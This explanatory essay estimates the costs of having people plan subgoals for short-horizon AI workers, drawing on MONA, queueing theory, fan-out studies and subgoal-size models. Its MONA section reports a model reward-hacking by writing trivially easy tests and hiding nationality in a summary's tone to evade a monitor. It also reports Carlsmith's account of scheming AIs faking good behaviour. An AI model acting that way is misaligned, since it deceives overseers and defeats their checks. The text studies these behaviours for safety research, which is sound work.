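# What it costs to keep people as the planners for short-horizon AI workers

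## People as planners and AI systems as short-horizon workers

One proposal for making advanced AI safer is to leave long-term planning to people and give AI systems only short, bounded tasks. A person, the *planner*, chooses a *subgoal*, which is a piece of a larger task whose result somebody can judge on delivery. An AI system, the *worker*, carries out the subgoal and stops. At the *handoff*, control returns to the planner, who checks the result and sets the next subgoal. This arrangement is appealing because no AI system in it needs a long-term goal, but the project can't move faster than a person can manage or follow a better plan than a person can make.

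Suppose a group of clinics wants an online booking system that would take a skilled developer 40 hours to build. The planner divides the project into 20 subgoals of about two hours each. This *subgoal size* is the time a skilled person would need; the AI worker may finish in minutes. One subgoal is to design the database, and the next is to import the clinics' old appointment records. When the imported records come back, the planner notices that many patients appear twice, so she moves removing duplicates ahead of the booking screen. The project has 20 handoffs, and at 19 of them she has to decide what comes next.

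Code often reaches her as a *pull request*, a proposed code change that others review before they merge it. The project ends in a *release*, a version of a program that its makers publish for use. Whether the worker can complete two-hour subgoals depends on its *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. With a horizon of exactly two hours, it would probably fail at about ten of the twenty subgoals.

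### Short-horizon systems and the case for them

The 50% time horizon measures ability, but a system is called *short-horizon* (or *myopic*) if it is built or trained so that only the result of its current step counts, whatever its ability. A model that could finish the booking system unaided might still be short-horizon in this sense.

Safety researchers want AI systems to have short horizons because a system with distant aims has a reason to treat its current task as a means to those aims. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, argues in his report *Scheming AIs* that training models on long-term goals makes scheming more likely. A scheming model, in his sense, fakes good behaviour during training to gain power later. He also expects developers to be strongly tempted to train models this way, because people want long-term results, such as a company that is profitable a year from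 now.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, give the idea a mathematical form. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, a system learns to choose at each step the action that maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step, the other terms are the rewards it can expect from later steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the later ones count. An action that earns little now may be well worth taking if it makes later reward easy to get. With γ at zero only r₁ remains, and the system gains nothing by preparing the ground for itself. Unfortunately it also gains nothing by doing honest groundwork. So Farquhar and colleagues add a term for approval, an overseer's estimate of how far the action improves the prospects of the whole task, and the system maximises

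r₁ + approval

Any foresight the system gains from training now comes through the overseer. The paper proves that a system trained this way has an incentive to influence its current state, its current reward and the current approval, but no later state or reward. An ordinary system has an incentive to influence all of them. The worker can still benefit from making a poor step look good to the person who approves it.

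The paper's experiments compare ordinary and short-horizon training on *reward hacking*, which is scoring well in a way the designer would not want. A small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that it never saw. With short-horizon training, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

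In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the application from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary in a way that evaded a monitor looking for it. The short-horizon version did about as well as possible without knowing the applicant's nationality.

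These are demonstrations on toy problems. The two language-model tasks had two steps each, and a third experiment used a small grid with two blocks and a camera. Language models and hand-built functions supplied the approval, so no person planned or reviewed anything. The experiments are decent evidence that the incentive works as the theory predicts, but they did not test how well or how fast a human planner would do the overseer's job. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not prevent reward hacking within a single step, and that a model may have learned bad behavior elsewhere in its training. In early 2025 they thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of that time.

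In this arrangement, a person chooses the subgoals and developers train the worker on single steps. A firm can do the first without the second by putting a human planner over a worker trained in the ordinary way on long tasks. The firm then has the extra work of every handoff but gets only some of the safety, because stopping a system after two hours does not remove the aims it learned in training.

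### Who proposed what

The idea is older than the name MONA. According to *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, an essay on its history and difficulties, Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought described it as supervision of process, and Holden Karnofsky later took it up, crediting it mainly to Paul Christiano. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts trusting a result because the system's past outputs turned out well with trusting it because one has checked that the steps are the right ones to take. To find out whether iron supplements are worth taking, for instance, a system might clarify the question, search for studies, check how biased and relevant each one is, discard the weak ones and combine the rest. A person can judge each of those steps without waiting years to see who became healthier. Ought sees the central problem as reducing long tasks to short ones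 that are "independently meaningful", a demanding condition that "import the old records" meets but "do the first twentieth of the booking system" does not.

Carlsmith's version concerns AI safety research. He thinks much of that work consists of tasks such as running short experiments, finding bugs in code or drafting papers under supervision, none of which seems to need a worker with long-term goals. People would think about the long-term consequences. He also lists four possible reasons for pessimism. Some necessary tasks may be too hard for people even to check. Developers may lack the control over a model's goals needed to keep them short-term. Someone could easily turn a powerful short-horizon system into a long-horizon one. Finally, the method may not compete with simply training systems on long-term goals, which is the objection a study of costs can help address.

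Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from the structure of the AI industry and imagines very capable AI as a large collection of services rather than a single agent pursuing its own ends. The forum LessWrong defines this kind of service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler expects machines to take over fast tactical decisions, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading. He expects people to keep control of strategy and lose little by doing so, because "if AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options".

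### Writing, approving and reviewing

The decision maker in Drexler's remark has less to do than the planner of the booking system, because she chooses from a list of options instead of writing the list of subgoals. The person in Carlsmith's main example also has less to do. She does not know how to make a billion dollars legally within a year, so she asks an AI system for a plan, and then for next steps as events unfold, and rewards only suggestions that look sound and honest. If she can recognise a good step, she may reach a goal that she could never have planned for. Ought goes further and points out that dividing up a task is itself a subtask, which the system could do.

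Studies often mix three human roles, which need separate names here. A person *writing the plan* decides what the 20 subgoals are and their order. A person *approving a plan* reads a list that an AI system has drawn up, perhaps strikes out two items, and lets the rest proceed. A person *reviewing finished work* reads the pull requests and decides whether they are good enough, whoever wrote the plan.

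Whether people write plans or only approve them also affects safety. Farquhar and colleagues describe a strict form of approval, in which the overseer asks how she would finish the task herself and favours only steps that would help her do so. This is among the safest options, but it limits the worker to plans she could have carried out. In a looser form, which they expect will often be the right one, she estimates how useful a step is, assuming the AI system will carry on from there. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, so the looser form allows better plans, but it also leaves much of the planning to the AI system.

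A reviewer who spends three hours on a pull request would have needed as long for the same code if an AI system had chosen the subgoal. Her time is therefore a cost of human planning only if a firm that let the AI system plan would also have skipped the review or done less of it. This matters a good deal when reading the evidence, because most of it comes from people reviewing AI work.

### The cost and its four parts

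The cost of keeping people as the planners is the value lost compared with using an equally skilled AI system that sets its own subgoals. For the booking system, we compare the arrangement with giving the same model the whole 40-hour project in one instruction and letting it divide up the work. Requiring equal skill keeps differences in model quality out of the cost. The cost is negative if the model plans so badly that the clinics do better with a person as the planner.

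Part of the loss is waiting. *Latency* is the clock time from the start of a project to its end, including the time a finished subgoal sits unread. A worker may finish in ten minutes and then sit idle until morning. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI agents, notes that checkpoints and frequent replanning add overhead that may conflict with the need for speed. It also gives the reason to accept that overhead: a small error early in a long task can grow into a severe failure later, when its origin is hard to trace. Removing the duplicate patients, for example, takes much less work at the second handoff than at the twentieth.

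Drexler responds to the worry about speed by arguing that a person in a hurry can scan a menu and choose quickly, and that a plan can authorise fast reactions in advance, as American nuclear strategy does. His argument is persuasive for a few large decisions a year, but much less so for 19 decisions in a 40-hour project, because hardly any of them are strategic in his sense and the worker has to wait for each one.

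Limited human attention is a separate loss, and it would remain even if planners always answered at once. One person can direct only so many workers, because each subgoal takes time to think out and describe, and each result takes time to check. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls humans "slow, and scarce" compared with advanced AI systems. Besides delaying the clinics' project when workers wait for her, the planner has to turn away other projects while she attends to it.

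Keeping people as the planners can also lead to worse plans. The standard illustration is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that it would be difficult, if not impossible, for a system trained by their method to find such a move, because no human overseer would have approved of it beforehand. Ought also admits that a system trained as a whole on a final score will almost always do better on that score, and notes that such systems displaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. But Go has a perfectly specified goal, and most projects do not. When a plan baffles the person in charge of a booking system, she cannot tell whether it is brilliant or a mistake.

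How much planning skill is at stake probably depends on the work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) lists steering a body of research, including dividing resources between directions, among the tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Handing this planning to an AI system would hardly help, since people would have to check its choices with the same flawed judgement. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, doubt that AI systems will be much better than people at long-term strategy.

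The AI system in the comparison does not plan perfectly either. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) finds that language-model agents which choose each step by how good it looks at the time make early commitments they cannot undo, and it proves that the resulting plans can be arbitrarily bad. Looking even one step ahead avoids some of these mistakes. In the human-planned arrangement, looking ahead is the planner's job, and a planner who picks whichever subgoal seems most useful today will make the same mistakes. In the grid experiment in *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues added random error to the overseer's foresight. The system then needed a longer horizon to perform well, but longer horizons made it more likely to cheat. So besides producing bad plans, poor human planning creates pressure to give up some of the safety that the arrangement was meant to provide.

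The last part is information lost at handoffs. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to describe a long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. For the colleague, they described goals and motives and left the method open. For the AI system, they spelled out steps, selected background documents and prescribed check-ins, because they didn't trust it to infer what they meant. One participant demanded a report at least once a day on what the system had learned, where it was stuck and whether its thinking had changed. The study is unusual in providing evidence about writing plans, but it shows only what people expect to be lost, because nobody ran the specifications. Short subgoals help people discover a misunderstanding after two hours of work instead of forty, but they require 20 descriptions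 instead of one.

Information is also lost when the worker reports back to the planner. Suppose the worker, while importing the records, finds that one clinic books 15-minute slots and the others book 20-minute slots. It truthfully reports that the import succeeded. The planner, who has not read the records, then orders a booking screen with a single slot length. An AI system that chose its own subgoals might still have had the 15-minute clinic in its working memory when it built the screen. The worker could report everything it saw, but then the planner would have to read it all. A participant in the study by Petridis and colleagues said that human attention is very expensive, and would not give a colleague 5,000 files.

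## Models of delay and throughput when one person directs fast workers

Waiting and limited attention are easier to quantify than bad plans or lost information because they depend on measurable times. A few simple models show how those times combine. The figures for the booking system are illustrative, not measured.

### How long one project takes

Suppose the worker is s times as fast as a skilled person. A project that would take the person W hours then needs W/s hours of machine work. The planner divides it into N subgoals. Each subgoal costs her c hours, in which she describes the task and later checks the result, and each finished result waits d hours before she gets to it. If the subgoals run one after another, the total time is

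T = W/s + N(c + d)

For the booking system, W is 40 hours and N is 20. If the worker is ten times as fast as a person and each handoff takes the planner 15 minutes, the machine work takes 4 hours and the handoffs take 5. The project then takes 9 hours if the planner always answers at once, which is 4.4 times as fast as a developer working alone. If each result waits an hour for her, the project takes 20 hours longer and is only 1.4 times as fast. These are working hours, so nights and weekends would add to the calendar time.

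| Worker's speed relative to a person | Total time with no wait | Total time with a one-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 45 hours | 65 hours |
| 10 times | 9 hours | 29 hours |
| 100 times | 5.4 hours | 25.4 hours |
| Unlimited | 5 hours | 25 hours |

The formula is a relative of Amdahl's law, which goes back to an argument that the computer architect Gene Amdahl made in 1967. If engineers speed up only part of a job, the rest of the job limits what they gain. When a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

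1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster, and this can never exceed 1/(1 − p). The human-planned project has a similar ceiling. As s grows, the speedup W/T approaches W/N divided by (c + d), which is the subgoal size divided by the time each handoff takes, waiting included. Two hours divided by 15 minutes is 8. So with no wait the clinics can get their system at most 8 times faster than a developer could build it, however fast the worker is. With a one-hour wait, the ceiling is 1.6.

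Unlike the slow part in Amdahl's case, handoffs are extra work that the arrangement creates, so a worker no faster than a person makes the project longer. Because handoffs limit the overall speedup, shortening them can save more time than making the worker faster. Doubling the worker's speed from 10 to 20 saves 2 hours, but if each result waits an hour, halving the wait saves 10.

We measure the delay from human planning by comparing the 9 hours with the time the same model would need for the whole project, not with a lone developer's 40 hours. With a single 15-minute handoff, that time is 4.25 hours. For a worker 100 times as fast as a person, the figures are 5.4 hours and about 40 minutes, so the relative delay grows as workers get faster.

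However, no careful firm would check 40 hours' worth of code in 15 minutes. If each handoff takes 10 minutes of checking and 5 minutes of choosing and describing the next subgoal, and the firm would check the code just as thoroughly with an AI planner, then human planning adds only 5 minutes for each of 19 subgoals. The total is about an hour and a half at any worker speed.

An AI system that sets its own subgoals can keep working while its earlier results wait for review, but a worker under a human planner has to wait for her to supply the next subgoal. So even in a firm that reviews everything, nearly all of the 20 hours of waiting is due to human planning.

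### Where the waiting comes from

An hour's wait does not require a careless planner. It is what the simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts for a planner who is busy 80% of the time. In this model, results reach one person at random moments, she deals with them one at a time, and the time each takes varies randomly around an average of c. If ρ is the share of her time that she is busy, the average wait is

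d = c × ρ/(1 − ρ)

The fraction ρ/(1 − ρ) is the average number of handoffs she already has when a new result arrives, including the one she is working on. When ρ is 80%, that number is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and four handoffs of 15 minutes each take her an hour.

As the planner gets busier, the wait rises slowly at first and then steeply. It is 15 minutes if she is busy half the time, 2 hours and 15 minutes at 90%, and 4 hours and 45 minutes at 95%. Results sometimes arrive in bunches, and a planner with little spare time needs most of a day to clear one. Her quiet half-hours don't help, because she can't check results before they arrive.

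This creates a trade-off between latency and *throughput*, the work finished per hour. Each hour of the planner's attention covers four subgoals, which together contain 8 hours of skilled work. If she is busy half the time, she gets 4 hours of skilled work done for each hour on the job, and the booking system takes 14 hours. At 80% she gets 6.4 hours done, but the project takes 29 hours. At 90% she gets 7.2 hours done, and the project takes 54 hours, longer than a developer would have needed alone. A firm with one urgent project should want its planner idle half the time, while a firm with a backlog of routine work should want her busy.

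The queueing formula also does not account for how workload affects the planner's own performance. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), a study of people supervising several drones at once, cites earlier experiments in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, the formula gives a wait of only 35 minutes. If planners resemble drone operators in this respect, a firm should stop adding to their workload well before the queue becomes intolerable.

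The formula suits a planner who receives results from many projects, or who also reviews her colleagues' code. It overestimates the wait if all her work comes from a few workers, because a worker that is waiting for her sends her nothing new. Suppose she runs two projects like the booking system, with one worker on each and the same random variation. She is then busy about 85% of the time, but the average wait is only about 8 minutes. Each project takes nearly 12 hours instead of 9, but she finishes two in that time. A third worker raises the wait to about 20 minutes and improves throughput only slightly, from one project every 5.9 hours on average to one every 5.2. With six workers the wait exceeds an hour, and she still cannot do better than one project every 5 hours.

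### How many workers one person can direct

Robotics researchers have studied this limit for more than twenty years under the name *fan-out*, the number of machines that one person can keep busy at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, gave the formula in 2003:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. If a robot can run alone for three minutes and needs one minute of attention, the person can serve three other robots before returning to it. She can therefore run four robots in total, and this number is called the fan-out. In the booking system, a two-hour subgoal keeps a worker busy for 12 minutes and takes 15 minutes of the planner's attention.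 The fan-out is (12 + 15)/15, or 1.8, so the planner cannot keep two workers fully occupied.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) measured the two times in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes, and the software forced them to leave each robot for a set period while they did arithmetic or guided another one. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot that followed a series of points chosen in advance still worked at about 40% of its capacity, while a robot that took one instruction at a time was at or near zero. Eight other students repeated part of the test with a real robot in a condemned building. The robot had trouble working out its own position there, and the advantage of advance instructions was less clear.

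The researchers then used measurements from 13 people to predict how well 24 others would manage teams of three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex ones, people with the less independent robots did better than predicted, because they parked their robots in different regions and used whichever was nearest to a new target. This strategy broke the formula's assumption that each robot has a separate job. Crandall and colleagues treat fan-out as an upper bound for identical, independent robots.

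These experiments concern planning more than review. People chose where each robot should go next, changed the goal when something went wrong, and could check progress by glancing at a map. A planner who has to read an imported database to check progress needs far longer, so the number of robots one person could direct does not carry over to AI workers. How fan-out responds to speed and skill may still carry over.

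A faster worker has a lower fan-out. At 20 times human speed, the two-hour subgoal takes 6 minutes and the fan-out falls to 1.4. At 100 times it is about 1.1. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested this in races with cash prizes, where people directed simulated robots searching a maze. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots, with nothing else changed, cut the average number in motion from 2.54 to 0.89, so people could not keep even one moving all the time. For robots that could bounce off obstacles and continue, a fivefold increase cut the number from 4.44 to 1.62. Olsen and Wood calculate fan-out by dividing the time a robot is active by the interaction time. The booking system's worker is idle while the planner attends to it, so by their formula its fan-out would be 12/15, or 0.8.

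More capable robots had the opposite effect. In another of their races, people kept an average of 1.46 of the simplest robots moving, but 5.11 of those that could plan a path around nearby obstacles. In a less cluttered maze, the second figure rose to 9.09. Progress in AI makes workers faster, which lowers fan-out, but also lets them go further without help, which raises it. Olsen and Wood could not observe when people were thinking about a particular robot, so they calculated interaction time from the formula itself, which weakens the experiment as a test of that formula. They checked that the calculated time stayed roughly constant across types of robot, and in most conditions it did.

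Output can stay the same when fan-out falls. The planner of the booking system can handle four subgoals an hour whether her workers run at 10 or 100 times human speed, so she can oversee at most 8 hours of skilled work per hour of attention. With faster workers, she needs fewer of them to reach that maximum, but the extra speed adds no output. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, which would be a poor choice if the aim is to reach the target quickly.

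To gain from faster workers, the planner has to give them larger subgoals. If the worker's speed doubles to 20 and subgoals double to four hours, each one again takes 12 minutes of machine time. The fan-out returns to 1.8, and an hour of her attention now covers 16 hours of skilled work. The computer scientist John Gustafson made a similar argument against Amdahl's law in 1988, when he observed that people who get more computing power tend to take on larger problems. But larger subgoals produce this gain only if the handoff still takes 15 minutes. If four hours' worth of code takes twice as long to describe and check, the handoff takes 30 minutes, the fan-out stays at 1.4, and she is back to 8 hours of skilled work per hour of attention. The gain therefore depends largely on whether checking time grows more slowly than the amount of work being checked. Larger subgoals also fail more often,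 which limits how large they should be.

### What happens when people fall behind

The original fan-out formula has no waiting in it. Cummings and Mitchell added the time that a machine spends needing help and not getting it:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Cummings and Mitchell tested the change with 12 people, each supervising four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones started with a finished plan, and the people revised it as targets and threats changed, so the task fell between writing a plan and approving one. When the measured waits were added to the formula, the predicted number of drones one person could handle fell by 36% to 67%.

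Most of that waiting occurred because the operator had not noticed that a drone needed something. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds for this reason, compared with 35 seconds in a queue while the operator dealt with another drone. A coding agent can send a message when it finishes its subgoal, so a human planner should lose less time this way. The risk of delay is greater if a worker goes wrong without stopping.

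Computer help did not always save the operator's attention. In one version, the software identified periods when several drones would need the operator at once and recommended schedule changes. Operators who had this help became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and left drones waiting. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, yet predicted capacity was still 36% lower with waiting than without. Drexler's planner, who picks quickly from a menu of good options, might have the same trouble if the menu keeps changing. But only three people used each version, so these results are only suggestive.

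Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, compared several fan-out formulas with how many robots people could manage. Twelve people used teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze before it blew up. They collected more objects as the team grew, up to six robots, but with six or eight they also lost more robots in the explosion. The best team size was four to six robots. None of the four prediction methods the study examined found this number consistently.

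The simple formula failed because neglect time depended on the person as well as the robot. People with two robots interfered constantly, changing routes whenever a robot seemed to behave oddly. People with eight left them alone for much longer, partly because they had no choice. As a result, the formula predicted a larger fan-out when Crandall and Cummings measured larger teams. Adding waiting time made the predictions steadier but too low. The same problem would affect an estimate based on developers who each run one AI worker, since they may check it more often than they need to.

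A person can also spend less attention on each worker by directing several at once or giving them a shared instruction. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), a study of robots that push objects aside to reach a target, one person guided four robots in parallel. If every task ran to its five-minute limit, 20 tasks would take 100 minutes of the operator's time one by one and 25 minutes in groups of four. When working in parallel, the robots planned slightly more slowly and had a lower success rate. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), on military robot swarms, notes that giving one command to many robots spreads the interaction time among them. The planner of the booking system could likewise describe a screen once and ask for it in six languages, though somebody would still have to check six translations.

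### What the models leave out

The time formula assumes that every subgoal succeeds. A worker whose 50% time horizon is two hours fails at about half of them. If each retry has the same chance of success and needs a full handoff, every subgoal takes two attempts on average, and the 9-hour project takes 18 hours, or 58 with hour-long waits. An AI system that plans for itself would also fail and retry, but without waiting for a person before each new attempt.

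It also assumes that a check finds every error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They missed silent defects and remained confident because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. The study concerned review rather than planning, but a planner who misses the duplicate patients at the second handoff will also choose the wrong third subgoal. A worker's accuracy also doesn't determine how much review it needs. The same survey cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one required human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%.

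A constant handoff time of 15 minutes is convenient but unrealistic, because a planner returning to a project has to remember what it was for and where it stood, which takes longer the more projects she has. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising an agent means keeping a mental model of a large and varied stream of information, and that measures of speed and throughput treat this effort as a separate matter. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers' oversight begins while they configure the agent and plan the work, and continues through checking, as a set of habits that change as they go. Measuring oversight time only from when the result arrives would miss much of this work.

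Some of the formula's omissions make the arrangement look worse than it is. The planner could run independent subgoals in parallel, so that much of the machine time and waiting would overlap, though the 20 handoffs would still take five hours of her attention. The formula also treats the human time each subgoal needs as fixed, but firms can replace some human effort with machine effort, and production data can help measure how much.

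She might also skip some handoffs. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes rules for when an agent should pause for a person and when it should continue alone, so that supervisors can use their limited attention where it matters. If half of the booking system's handoffs were routine and she skipped them, the project would take 6.5 hours instead of 9. She could write the rule herself, for example by letting the worker go straight from the database to the import if all its tests pass. But if the worker judges whether a situation is routine, it is making a decision that the arrangement was supposed to leave to her.

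## Models of how large each subgoal should be

The planner of the booking system divided a 40-hour project into two-hour subgoals. If she had chosen subgoals of a few minutes, she would have directed almost everything the worker did, while a single 40-hour subgoal would have left her nothing to plan. Larger subgoals therefore give the worker more autonomy and reduce human oversight, and a few formal models show the drawbacks of each choice.

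### Giving up control until a subgoal ends

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gave reinforcement learning its standard description of this kind of arrangement. It defines an *option* as a course of action that can last many steps, with a set of situations in which it can start, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. Opening a door, for example, can start wherever there is a door, consists of reaching for the knob and turning it, and stops when the door is open. A higher-level policy picks an option, waits for it to end and then picks the next. In the booking system, a person takes the place of the higher-level policy, and each option is a subgoal for an AI worker.

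Longer options make planning easier. In one example, a program found the best routes to a goal through a grid of four rooms. When it planned in single moves, each round of calculation extended the plan by one square. When it planned with options that led from anywhere in a room to a doorway, the plan was complete and optimal after two rounds. The person planning the booking system also has less to work out if she thinks in units like "import the old records".

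The disadvantage is that the higher level cannot change course partway through. In another example, a system crossed open ground by heading for one of seven landmarks at a time. The best route that went all the way to each landmark took 600 steps, while the best possible route took 425. When the system could abandon a landmark as soon as another looked better, it took 474 steps, which eliminated nearly three quarters of the extra steps. Sutton and colleagues prove that such interruptions never make the expected result worse if the system knows the true value of its options.

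Interrupting a subgoal took almost no extra work in that example because the program had already calculated those values. A human planner has to read unfinished work to judge whether changing course would help, which takes much of the time that a handoff would. A quicker method is to write a stopping rule into the subgoal, such as "stop if more than one patient in a hundred appears twice", but the rule only covers problems the planner anticipated.

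### The size that finishes work fastest

Suppose the worker is equally likely to go wrong in each hour's worth of skilled work, at a rate λ. The chance that it completes a subgoal of L hours correctly is then e^(−λL). Suppose also that the planner catches every failure at the handoff and the worker redoes the whole subgoal, with the same chance of success each time. As before, c is the handoff time, s is the worker's speed relative to a person, and one attempt takes c + L/s hours. The average time needed for each hour's worth of correct work is

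(c + L/s) / (L × e^(−λL))

Small subgoals make this figure high because each handoff covers little work. Large ones make it high because the worker fails more often and loses more work each time. To find the lowest point, we take the logarithm, differentiate with respect to L and set the result to zero:

1/(cs + L) + λ − 1/L = 0

Multiplying through by L(cs + L) gives

λL² + λcsL − cs = 0

and the positive solution is

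L = ½ × (√((cs)² + 4cs/λ) − cs)

The product cs is the amount of skilled work the worker could have done during one handoff. If a handoff takes 15 minutes and the worker is ten times as fast as a person, cs is 2.5 hours of a person's work.

If the worker's 50% time horizon is two hours, the best subgoal is about 1.7 hours, so the planner's two-hour subgoals were about right. For a worker with a 12-hour horizon, λ is ln 2 / 12, or about 0.058, and the best subgoal is about 5.4 hours. The table shows how much faster this second worker and its planner would be than a lone developer.

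| Subgoal size | Chance of success | Speed-up with no wait | Speed-up with a one-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 hours | 89% | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 5.4 hours | 73% | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 9.7 hours | 57% | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 hours | 31% | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 40 hours | 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

With 15-minute subgoals, the pair is slower than a developer working alone. If each result waits an hour for the planner, c rises to 1.25 hours and the best size rises to 9.7 hours, at which the worker fails more than 40% of the time. Slow planners should therefore hand over more work at a time, even though the worker will fail more often. Near the best size, small errors in choosing L have little effect on the speed-up. With no wait, any L from 4 to 8 hours gives a speed-up of at least 4.8.

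In the last row, the clinics give the model the whole project in one instruction and check only at the end. By this formula, the project then takes about 43 hours, compared with 8 hours when a human planner splits it into eight five-hour subgoals. The time saved comes from the frequent checking rather than the human planning, so the firm would get the same benefit if an AI system chose the subgoals and a person checked the work just as often. If each handoff includes 10 minutes of checking and 5 of planning, as before, an equally skilled AI planner would raise the best speed-up from 5.0 to 5.6. A single instruction for all 40 hours is the fastest choice only when the worker's horizon exceeds about 240 hours.

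*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for a language model that works through a chain of steps and returns to its last checked result after a failure. When failures are rare and checks take little effort, the best subgoal size is close to √(cs/λ). The same square root appears in J. W. Young's rule for how often a long computation should save its progress. Because of the square root, subgoals should grow more slowly than the worker's ability. If the worker's horizon rises fourfold, from 12 to 48 hours, the best subgoal slightly more than doubles, to 12 hours.

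Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model made an error in about 5% of steps, and a program checked its results perfectly. When a check cost as much as 1, 4 or 16 steps, the formula correctly predicted that the cheapest interval between checks, among those tested, would be 4, 8 or 16 steps respectively. This is close to the easiest case for the formula because the steps were all alike and no person planned or reviewed anything.

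### When larger subgoals take longer to check

The table uses an assumed handoff time of 15 minutes for subgoals of every size. Suppose that, on top of those 15 minutes, checking takes a fraction β of the time a skilled person would have needed for the work. Each hour's worth of finished work then takes at least β hours of the planner's time, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/β, however fast or reliable the worker is.

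If β is one tenth, so that she spends 6 minutes checking each hour's worth of work, the pair can be at most 10 times as fast as a developer. A worker with a speed of 10 also needs 6 minutes to do that work, which lowers the limit to 5. Adding the fixed 15 minutes and the failures of a worker with a 12-hour horizon lowers the best speed-up to about 3, with subgoals of about 4 hours.

If handoffs have no fixed part, large subgoals save no checking time and only increase the loss from each failure. Zhao and colleagues show that the best interval is then a single step. The case for large subgoals therefore depends on the size of this fixed part, such as the time the planner needs to remember the project or notice that a result has arrived.

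### Do workers fail at a constant rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the constant failure rate to explain data from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR had given AI agents 170 tasks, mainly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and compared their success with how long each task takes a person. The agents worked without human planning or review.

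If an agent fails at a constant rate, its 50% time horizon works like a half-life. An agent that succeeds half the time on a one-hour task should succeed a quarter of the time on a two-hour task, and its 80% horizon should be 0.32 of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He suggested that long tasks contain many parts, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

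In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to the METR data, in which the chance of success is

e^(−(L/a)^k)

where a sets the overall scale. A shape k of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower k means that the rate falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found a k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Compared with the half-life model, agents did worse on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and better on longer ones.

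This makes little difference to the best subgoal size. With k at 0.6 and the same 12-hour horizon, the best size rises from 5.4 to 6.3 hours and the speed-up falls from 5.0 to about 4.5. A planner who kept using 5.4-hour subgoals would lose less than 1% of the speed-up.

Averaging may also create the illusion of a decline. Suppose some tasks are hard and others easy, and each has its own constant failure rate. As length increases, almost all the successes soon come from the easy tasks. The average failure rate then seems to fall, although each task's rate is constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like those fitted to METR's data are compatible even with a failure rate that rises during a task.

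Repeated attempts at the same task give more evidence about whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, two attempts at a four-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at an equally demanding eight-hour task. If two successes are rarer than that, the rate is falling, and if they are more common, it is rising. Ruiqi Zhao found no good evidence of a falling rate in METR's data. For the five strongest models in an older release of the data, the results pointed to a rising rate. In a newer release, that finding disappeared when the analysis used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The finding also rests on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, and it might only mean that difficulty grows faster than human working time.

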